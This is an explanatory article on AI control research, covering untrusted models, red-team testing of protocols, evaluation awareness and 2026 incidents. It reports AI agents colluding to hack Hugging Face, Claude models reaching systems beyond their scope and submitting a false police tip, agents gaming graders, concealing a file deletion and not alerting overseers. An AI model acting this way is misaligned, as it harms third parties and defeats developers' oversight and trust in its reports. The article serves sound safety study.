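# AI control: limiting the harm an untrusted AI model can do

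## What it means not to trust an AI model

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how a developer can use an AI model without serious harm, even if the model is trying to cause harm. Researchers in a larger field, AI alignment, try to make a model's aims match what its developers intend. Control researchers start from the possibility that alignment has failed, or that nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. They look for safeguards that would keep people safe anyway, such as checks on a model's work and limits on what it can access.

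In AI control, an untrusted model is one that a developer treats as possibly hostile because nobody can confirm its aims. The label doesn't accuse the model of anything. Bank managers similarly require two signatures on a large transfer without having concluded that their clerks are thieves, because they can't verify the clerks' intentions and a mistake would be expensive.

### Why training does not reveal a model's aims

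An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Such programs are often created automatically, by learning from data (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). A language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers then refine it in a stage called post-training, which accounts for a growing share of recent gains in ability, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running software or changing files, rather than only answering questions. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent's bad action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

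Developers don't write down the model's aims during this process. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs score well, and a good score is compatible with more than one aim. In the blog post *Scalable AI control*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a user who trains a system by pressing a button whenever it does a task well. The system becomes a world-class party planner and can now judge parties better than the user can. She can reward only the plans that look good to her, so training pushes the system towards such plans, whether or not they would lead to good parties. The button presses alone wouldn't show whether the system had learned to plan good parties or to produce plans that look good to her.

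Knowing the target of the training does not settle the matter either. Christiano has pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and yet it would be wrong to describe a human being as someone who aims to maximise it. (He has also conceded that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" and "intention" to an AI at all. In this literature they are shorthand for whatever steers a model's behaviour across situations, and need not imply anything like human desire.)

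The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, thinks the deepest difficulty lies in testing the model. Developers most want to know whether a model would turn down a chance to do something catastrophic when the attempt would succeed, but they cannot safely give it such a chance. They can watch the model only where misbehaviour would fail, and must then infer how it will act where misbehaviour would work. A model with bad aims and some understanding of its position has a reason to behave well in exactly the situations that developers can watch.

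Passing a test is weak evidence that a model can be trusted if a hostile model can usually recognise the test. As an invented example, suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is hiding hostile aims at 10 percent. An honest model always passes the test, and a hostile one recognises it, and so passes, nine times in ten. After a pass, the chance of hostility is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

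The remaining hope is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues judged that it was not yet mature enough to catch a model that merely appears aligned. Casper and Mindermann reported that by July 2026 some developers were using it to supplement their tests, but they thought it unclear how much it adds to simpler methods. Developers also cannot rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because models have presented a logical argument for an answer they took from a hint they were not supposed to use.

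### Motives and options

A developer in this position can try to shape what the model wants, or can limit what it is able to do.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them is aligned even if he prefers oranges, since she is trying to do what he wants. Christiano did not count confinement as alignment, because locking an AI in a very secure box might stop it from causing trouble but would not change what it was trying to do.

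A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues use the word for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, including even a model whose training has left it with something like an instinctive bias, or one that causes harm without trying to hide it. Scheming, a narrower term, means deliberately deceiving developers to pursue unintended aims. It is the hardest case for anyone who relies on tests, for the reason Carlsmith gives.

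In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes an AI's motives, from "option control", which shapes the choices available to it. One of his examples is an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how content she is with honest work, how much she wants the money, how she feels about the act itself, how bad failure would be, and how likely the theft is to succeed.

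Suppose the stolen money is worth 100 to her, getting caught is worth −50, honest work is worth 0, and her distaste for stealing subtracts 10 whether or not she is caught. With an even chance of success, the expected value of theft is 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so she steals. If the company tightens the payment system until she has only a 30 percent chance, the expected value falls to 30 − 35 − 10 = −15, and she stays honest even though her character hasn't changed. The company could instead have left the system alone and hired someone more scrupulous. If that person's distaste subtracted 30, theft at even odds would have an expected value of −5, and she would stay honest too.

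A man with no distaste for stealing and nothing to fear from getting caught will try to steal however small his chance of success. If success is worth 100 to him, a 30 percent chance is worth 30, and a 1 percent chance is still worth 1. Deterrence does not work on him, so the company is safe only if his attempts fail. AI control in the strict sense prepares for an AI model that would act as he does.

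Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk focus too much on two extremes: an AI so well motivated that people could trust it with any amount of power, and safety measures that hold however bad the AI's motives are. Human societies mostly rely on a mix of the two, making crime difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong. A similar mix seems likely to be what keeps people safe from AI in practice. He grants that the extreme cases are simpler to analyse and offer extra comfort, and this is a large part of their appeal for control research. If a safeguard holds against the worst motives, its designers do not have to settle what the model's motives are.

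Carlsmith also says that limiting an AI's options works less well as the AI grows more capable. The risk of failure would do little to deter an AI with very many easy routes to power, and if one route were closed or required something it objected to doing, it could take another. He hopes that people could use somewhat weaker AIs to keep the strongest one from reaching that position.

### How "control" changed its meaning

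The distinction is older than the current vocabulary, and earlier literature uses the same words with different meanings. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "control problem" for the whole problem of avoiding disaster from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, he modelled it on a problem from economics, in which a sponsor wants an employee to carry out her wishes but the employee may have wishes of his own. A developer has the same problem with an AI.

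Bostrom sorted the possible answers into "motivation selection" and "capability control", which correspond closely to Carlsmith's motives and options. Under capability control he discussed isolating the AI from the world, giving it incentives to cooperate, limiting its abilities or its information, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. He insisted that any precautions had to be in place before superintelligence arrived, because it might be impossible to constrain the AI afterwards. The legal scholar John Danaher highlighted this point in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

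The reading-group guide raises an objection to capability control that still has force. Boxes and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use it fully, so a less careful developer with an unconstrained AI would soon pull ahead. The guide then suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because a constrained AI might be almost as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Control researchers today are making a similar bet, though mostly about models well short of superintelligence.

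Christiano used "control" in a wider sense. In 2015 and 2016 he wrote a blog called "AI control", and its index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists about forty posts. In *Scalable AI control* he defined the term as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities, which is close to what most people now call alignment. He began to distinguish the three terms in a November 2016 post titled *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. In 2017 he replaced "control" with "alignment", after an email discussion in which a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, objected to the older word.

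By 2018 he described the control problem as coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. One approach, alignment, was to prevent this difference from arising, and he saw a tentative consensus in favour of it. Few people advocated accepting the difference and coping with it. Other writers still used "control problem" broadly. In an essay for OpenMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "AI control problem" as the task of keeping systems of arbitrarily high intelligence strictly under human control.

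The narrower sense of "control" dates from December 2023, when researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, published a paper on getting useful work out of a model that might be trying to subvert its overseers. Usage still varies somewhat. Casper and Mindermann use "control" as engineers do, to mean watching a system once it exists and stepping in where needed, as a thermostat does with a boiler, whether or not the system resists. They treat AI that may actively undermine its overseers as a particularly hard problem within that larger subject, and warn that other authors define these terms differently.

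### The model as an insider

Computer security has decades of practice in guarding against people who may be disloyal. Security practitioners distinguish attackers who must break in from people who are already inside. An employee has a password, knows where the valuable files are, and has a legitimate reason to open many of them, so stronger defenses against break-ins don't stop a disloyal one. Employers can respond without knowing which employee is disloyal. They give each person only the access that the job requires, a rule called least privilege. They also keep logs, look for unusual activity, and require a colleague's approval before risky steps.

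Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same thinking to AI. They propose treating the model as an "untrusted insider", as a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. The comparison fits agents well because a coding agent at an AI company may need to read the company's software and run programs on its machines, which is the same access a malicious employee would want. Casper and Mindermann likewise put least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

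The analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the defender. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised work than human employees, which would let a developer limit each system's access more tightly. A developer can also use one model to read what another writes, at a scale human reviewers couldn't match for a large workforce.

Other differences make an AI model harder to guard against than a human insider. The monitor is itself an AI model, and might even be a copy of the one it watches. It may be misaligned too, in which case it could choose not to report what it sees. Shah and colleagues therefore want any argument for the safety of such a system to hold up even if the models collude. Human insiders also have salaries, reputations and liberty to lose. It is much less clear what a model would have to lose, and the example of the man in the arithmetic above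 shows why that matters.

### Misuse and honest mistakes

Many of the safeguards that chatbot users encounter guard against misuse, where the user means harm. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners. Bengio and colleagues list scams and fraud among the harms that people already use AI to commit. Developers respond by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, and restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users. A trained refusal relies on the model to help stop a harmful user. Control research cannot rely on the model in this way, because it treats the model itself as a possible source of harm.

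An honest mistake involves no adversary. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. If the agent had known that the line would burn out and that its developers did not want this, the same blackout would have been a case of misalignment. Ordinary engineering practice, such as thorough testing and gradual release, works well against honest mistakes because the AI is not trying to hide them.

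Real incidents may mix these categories. A misaligned model could recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own weights out of the company, and Shah and colleagues would then apply the defences against misuse and misalignment together. Some measures help whatever the cause. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval before it reroutes power is less likely to cause a blackout by accident or on purpose. But a measure has to meet a different standard when an opponent may be trying to get around it. A check that catches 99 of every 100 random errors may catch none of the errors introduced by a model that has worked out which kind gets through.

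## What the founding paper proposed and found

Finding out whether a safeguard would stop a hostile model requires testing it against one, or against something that behaves like one. The Redwood Research team set out to run such a test in 2023. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024) studies protocols, which are fixed arrangements of safety measures under which a developer uses a model.

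Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether a model could do serious harm if it were misaligned, rather than the usual question of whether it is aligned. The risk that a model deliberately causes a disaster is the chance that it is hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile model would succeed. For illustration, if a developer puts the chance of hostility at 10 percent and the chance of success at 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent. A protocol that cuts the chance of success to 2 percent lowers the risk to 0.2 percent without changing the chance of hostility.

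The developer's 10 percent estimate may be badly wrong. But even if the model were certainly hostile, the risk would be only 2 percent, so the developer can set an upper limit on the risk without knowing the model's aims. This limit doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, which can do harm even if the model isn't hostile. It also depends on the 2 percent figure being accurate, and so on whether anyone can measure it.

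### Are abilities easier to measure than aims?

The argument depends on a model's aims being hard to measure, and the evidence for that has grown since 2023. Casper and Mindermann cite a test of Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside group. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Tests also miss behaviour that a model isn't hiding. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to show how excessively its GPT-4o model flattered users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

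A model's abilities should be easier to test than its intentions, because the tester doesn't have to hide the test from the model. The tester can tell the model to cause as much harm as it can, give it tools and many attempts, and see what it manages to do.

Casper and Mindermann think that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and some developers have said the same about their own models' knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose.

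Control researchers can ask the narrower question of whether a model can do a particular kind of harm through a particular protocol, with the access and checks that the developer has chosen. Similarly, a bank can test whether a clerk could embezzle money by having someone try to push a false payment through its system, without assessing everything else the clerk can do. The premise seems right as a comparison, provided that the developer does set the conditions. It gets weaker as the model gains more tools and freedom, because there are then more routes to try.

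### Why the tests assume the worst

Greenblatt and colleagues took the attacker's side, a practice called red-teaming, and looked for strategies that an untrusted model could use to defeat each protocol. In *AI Control*, the post that announced the paper on December 13, 2023, they said they wanted techniques that work even if several instances of an AI are colluding.

A protocol that holds against a determined attacker should also hold against a milder one. The approach also avoids much of the problem with testing a model's aims, which is that a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. Such a model can't spoil a test in which the red team supplies the bad behaviour, unless the red team relies on the model to invent the attacks, because it could then hold back its best ideas.

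The method's weak point is its reliance on the red team, because a protocol that stops the worst attack the red team finds may still fail against a worse one. When the testers are better at sabotage than the model, they can plausibly claim to have covered what it would do. That claim gets harder to believe as models overtake people at sabotage. Assuming the worst also means the developer pays for checks on a model that may be honest, and somebody has to weigh the added safety against the lost usefulness.

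### The result

The paper tested protocols for solving a sequence of programming problems without ever submitting subtly wrong code. Such code is a reasonable stand-in for sabotage because it can pass for competent work until it fails. The untrusted model was GPT-4, which was treated as hostile. The protocols could also use GPT-3.5, a weaker model treated as trusted, and a limited amount of reliable human labour. Some of the protocols improved substantially on simple baselines.

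This result compares protocols and doesn't show that any of them is safe. If a protocol cut successful attacks from 40 in 100 to 10 in 100 (again, invented numbers), that would be a substantial improvement, but the protocol would still be useless to a company that couldn't tolerate a single successful attack. The result also isn't evidence about GPT-4's own goals, since the hostility came from the red team.

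The result supports the claim that people can rank protocols by testing them against the same attacks. A developer who can't tell whether a model is aligned can at least find out which of two ways of using it is harder for the model to abuse. Few people had tried to answer that question by experiment before 2023.

### What a clean record can show

Even if a later protocol did much better, and a red team made 300 attempts without getting any harmful code through, the protocol might still fail occasionally. By the rule of three in statistics, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 trials.

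The reasoning is short. If a protocol fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A protocol that failed one time in 100 would therefore produce a clean record slightly less than 5 percent of the time, and a worse protocol would do so even less often. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. (The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. It does not mean that this particular protocol has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, which also depends on what one believed before the test.)

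Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AI safety tests. The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Getting the limit down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, still considers a lack of failures strong evidence when a bad system would fail often. In a test with 520 trials, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be if the failure rate in question is above roughly one in 750, and weaker if it is below that.

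Whether a 1 percent success rate per attack is low enough depends partly on what the developer does after an attack fails. If the developer blocks each attack and lets the model carry on, a hostile model that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer catches the first failed attack and withdraws the model, the model's total chance of success is about 1 percent.

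### Only for the conditions tested

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but red-team trials often aren't. Test problems tend to come in families of near-copies. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, 300 trials in families of ten, with a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family, are equivalent to roughly 158 independent trials. That would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. Repeated attacks by one person can reduce the effective number of trials much further. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial.

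A larger problem is that a hostile model doesn't pick its attacks at random. Imagine that programmers can plant ten kinds of flaw, and that a protocol always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. A red team that tries only the first nine will see the protocol catch all 300 of its attacks, and will report that the protocol fails less than 1 percent of the time. A model that has found the gap will use the tenth kind and succeed every time. The red team's figure is correct for the attacks it tried, but it doesn't apply to the model's. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures places no limit on failures in real use unless something links the test conditions to the real ones. In AI control, that link is the claim that the red team tried attacks at least as good as the model's.

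No number of trials can establish this claim, though a good red team can make it more credible. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would find harm 90 percent of the time in an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a harm that appears once in 1,000 answers, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to lower the odds as much. Testers can know the 90 percent figure only by trying the campaign on a model they already know to be dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models and almost never report the result. The equivalent in control is to attack a protocol that everyone expects to be weak. The simple baselines in the 2023 paper partly serve this purpose, because a red team that beats them has shown that it can defeat at least some protocols.

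Medical researchers face the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Red teams can check more thoroughly because they know which programs they sabotaged. That advantage disappears in real use, where an unnoticed flaw looks the same as no flaw.

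The results also depend on the models used, and the models of 2023 are long superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, in its service for outside programmers. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that the old GPT-4 versions went offline that day. OpenAI's published retirement schedule lists GPT-5, a much later model, for shutdown on December 11.

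The figures that Greenblatt and colleagues measured don't necessarily carry over to newer models. A stronger untrusted model may plant flaws that are harder to find, while a stronger trusted model may find more of them, and the 2023 results don't show which effect will be larger. The method carries over much better, but developers have to repeat the tests with each new model.

### The wider claim

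The researchers' aims went well beyond programming problems. They argue that AI companies should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if powerful AIs are misaligned and try to subvert those measures. They think "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required" to reach this standard for early AIs that are useful enough to transform the world, and that reaching it would substantially reduce the risk from intentional subversion. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) quotes this position in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, where he disputes that the field deserves priority.

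The claim is that companies could prevent unacceptable outcomes with known methods, not that they will or that doing so will be cheap. The 2023 result is consistent with this claim, because the improvements came from existing models and methods, but it falls well short of establishing it. Beating a baseline doesn't show that the methods would prevent unacceptable outcomes. An agent inside an AI company also has many more ways to do damage than a model that hands in answers to programming problems.

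The word "early" also matters a lot, because the tests depend on a red team that can match the model. Shlegeris, replying to Wentworth, was a little more hopeful on this point. He thought control techniques would probably reduce the risk even from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted the phrase was vague. He also called control a research direction and said it was not a complete plan.

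In the same reply he conceded that he and his colleagues had mostly studied how to stop scheming AIs from causing "concentrated catastrophes", because that was technically simpler. They hoped to do more on getting useful research out of such AIs. Counting failures can expose a model that plants one disastrous flaw, because a check can catch the flaw and a tester can record it. But a model that does slightly worse research than it could, month after month, may never do anything that counts as a failure in a single trial, so a tester who applied the rule of three to its work would record zero failures.

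## Why developers may not trust their own models

The red team behind the 2023 paper had to create the hostile behaviour itself. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of their own models attacking or misleading outside organisations that nobody had asked them to interact with. Most of these models seem to have been trying to finish a task rather than plotting against their developers. That is hard to confirm, partly because tests, the usual way of checking, have become less informative.

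### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave better during tests without any intent to deceive, much as a learner drives more carefully during her driving test. Developers may then learn little from the tests about how the model will behave in use.

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann report that over the past year some leading models have recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour in response. They say this has clearly undermined some test results already. They are less sure about the future, since nobody knows how reliably a model could recognise a well-designed test. They suggest removing cues that reveal a test, monitoring for suspicious behaviour during the test, and designing controls that later models would find hard to evade.

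Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether a new model is an improvement. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 10 percent of test runs and never recognises a test. Its successor breaks the rule just as often when it takes the situation to be real, but it recognises 60 percent of the tests and never breaks the rule in those. The successor will break the rule in only 4 percent of test runs, so it will look better to the developer even though its behaviour in real use has not changed. Counting the runs in which a model remarks that it is in a test helps a little, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

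A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe the real world is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

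The models' mistaken belief that nothing was real doesn't show that they meant no harm, at least in the case of Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic's researchers edited one of the transcripts to give clearer signs that the network was real, that model recognised that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. One of its tests, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

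About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. People had previously believed only one or two agents attacked it directly (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

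The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

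The agents were trying to raise their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden data by cheating, but they kept going because they believed that the grader would also check whether they had found it in the proper way. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the days they spent intruding into another company did not raise their scores.

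Many of the agents recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment. One wrote that the target was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its access. Only a few of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and investigators found none that actually did.

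This last finding matters for control because a developer may want to use one copy of a model to watch another. The agents' silence shows that a developer can't count on an agent to report what it sees without being asked. It doesn't show that a model assigned to watch others would fail at the job, since these agents had no orders to watch one another.

The finding comes from six days of work on OpenAI's premises, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They examined a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes with great confidence. The investigation could therefore have missed an agent that did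 try to raise the alarm.

Greenblatt was also the first author of the 2023 paper, which called for techniques that hold up even if several instances of a model collude. In July, hundreds of instances coordinated without permission, although planning for collusion had looked rather pessimistic in 2023. They didn't coordinate very well, and some blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI treats this as an example of agents adopting goals from one another, so a developer may have to worry about what a model reads from other agents as well as what it learned in training.

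### Claude on real websites

The Hugging Face incident happened during a test that encouraged hacking, so it may exaggerate how models behave in routine work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, covers a wider range of settings. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

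Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed over the summer. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The case that drew the most attention took place on July 18. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. Claude filled it in, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

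Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to detectives. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the model submitted it, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

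Claude had nothing obvious to gain from the Philadelphia police. Most likely, it was producing a plausible example of someone using the form, and either didn't realize that a real detective might read the result or didn't give that possibility enough weight. A person with the same written instructions would almost certainly have known better. Although the case is a poor example of hostility, it shows why a developer might want someone to approve an agent's actions before they reach the outside world.

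### Failed alignment or poor security?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners have drawn very different lessons from these incidents. Safety researchers have largely seen a crisis for alignment, and expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly. Cybersecurity practitioners have largely seen companies that failed to take basic precautions, and do not think the incidents mark a new stage in what AI can do to computer systems.

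The view that these incidents were security failures has considerable support. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what the activity meant, and the tests resumed. In Anthropic's four cases, someone had set up the exercise wrongly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

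Another incident fits that reading less well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The model had the same access in the other 34 runs but took no such actions, so internet access alone can't explain its behaviour in the nine.

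OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in July. Stronger containment would have kept the agents in, but it would not have removed any such inclination.

The two readings conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Weak security can explain how a model was able to do something harmful, but not why it tried. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents it had disclosed in July on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI's list of contributing causes is similarly mixed.

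Kapoor and Narayanan also look for a middle position, though they lean towards security. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra investment in control is likely to do more good than extra investment in alignment. But they don't think old security methods are enough, because securing AI agents is an unsolved problem and the agents keep improving.

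The remaining disagreement is about whether such incidents will continue. If poor security was the main cause, companies that fix their configurations and check their security alerts should see few of them. If the main cause was what the models learned in training, incidents will continue as more capable models find gaps that their developers have missed. The record so far can't settle this, because both companies changed their security and their training after the summer, so a year with few incidents wouldn't show which change had helped.

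### What a rate of cheating measures

Incidents also give a poor estimate of how often models misbehave, because some are more likely to be discovered than others. Testers can instead give models a fixed set of tasks and count how often they cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

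In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

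In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This could have been carelessness, as the agent had no apparent reason to harm the other team. The task was complete by the scorer's criteria.

Small differences between the best models mean little. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so each model went through at least 125 runs, and 0.8 percent of 125 is a single run. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true cheating rate of up to about 2.4 percent. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But uncertainty of this size could not explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, at least for these scenarios.

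How often a model cheats depends on its instructions and tools as well as on the model itself, so another set of scenarios might give quite different numbers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the added instructions than without them.

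Measured rates of cheating also depend on what the testers detect. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that its figures show what its review tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched its records may have missed some cases. It counted an action as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It never prompted a model to cheat, but all five models it tested did. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards.

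None of these rates measures hostile intent. A low rate is some reassurance that a model isn't careless, but it is very little evidence about whether the model is hiding its aims. A model that hides its aims would have good reason to keep a clean record in tests, so a low rate may even be a sign of hostility. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is secretly hostile at 10 percent, and that 90 percent of hostile models, but only 50 percent of honest ones, would have a rate below 1 percent. Seeing a rate below 1 percent would then raise the chance of hostility to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and they are not a case against well-behaved models, since better training also lowers the rate.

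The cheating rates are still useful for choosing an agent for unattended work, because a model that cheats in half its runs will cause trouble whatever its motives. Cawley (2026) made a stronger claim in the headline of a report on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Whether that is true depends on how cheating is related to scheming.

### Shortcuts and scheming

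An agent that takes a shortcut is still trying to complete its assigned task, or at least to get credit for it, whereas a schemer deceives in pursuit of some other aim. The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment were clearly shortcuts. The models never strayed from the exercises, never tried to hide the evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, so they were trying to deceive somebody. Some also stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and login details that might be useful to the group. This behaviour is closer to scheming than anything in Anthropic's four cases. But the agents' deception was aimed at a test score, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, described days of coordinated work to trick the scorer. The published findings contain no evidence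 of a plan that would have continued after the test.

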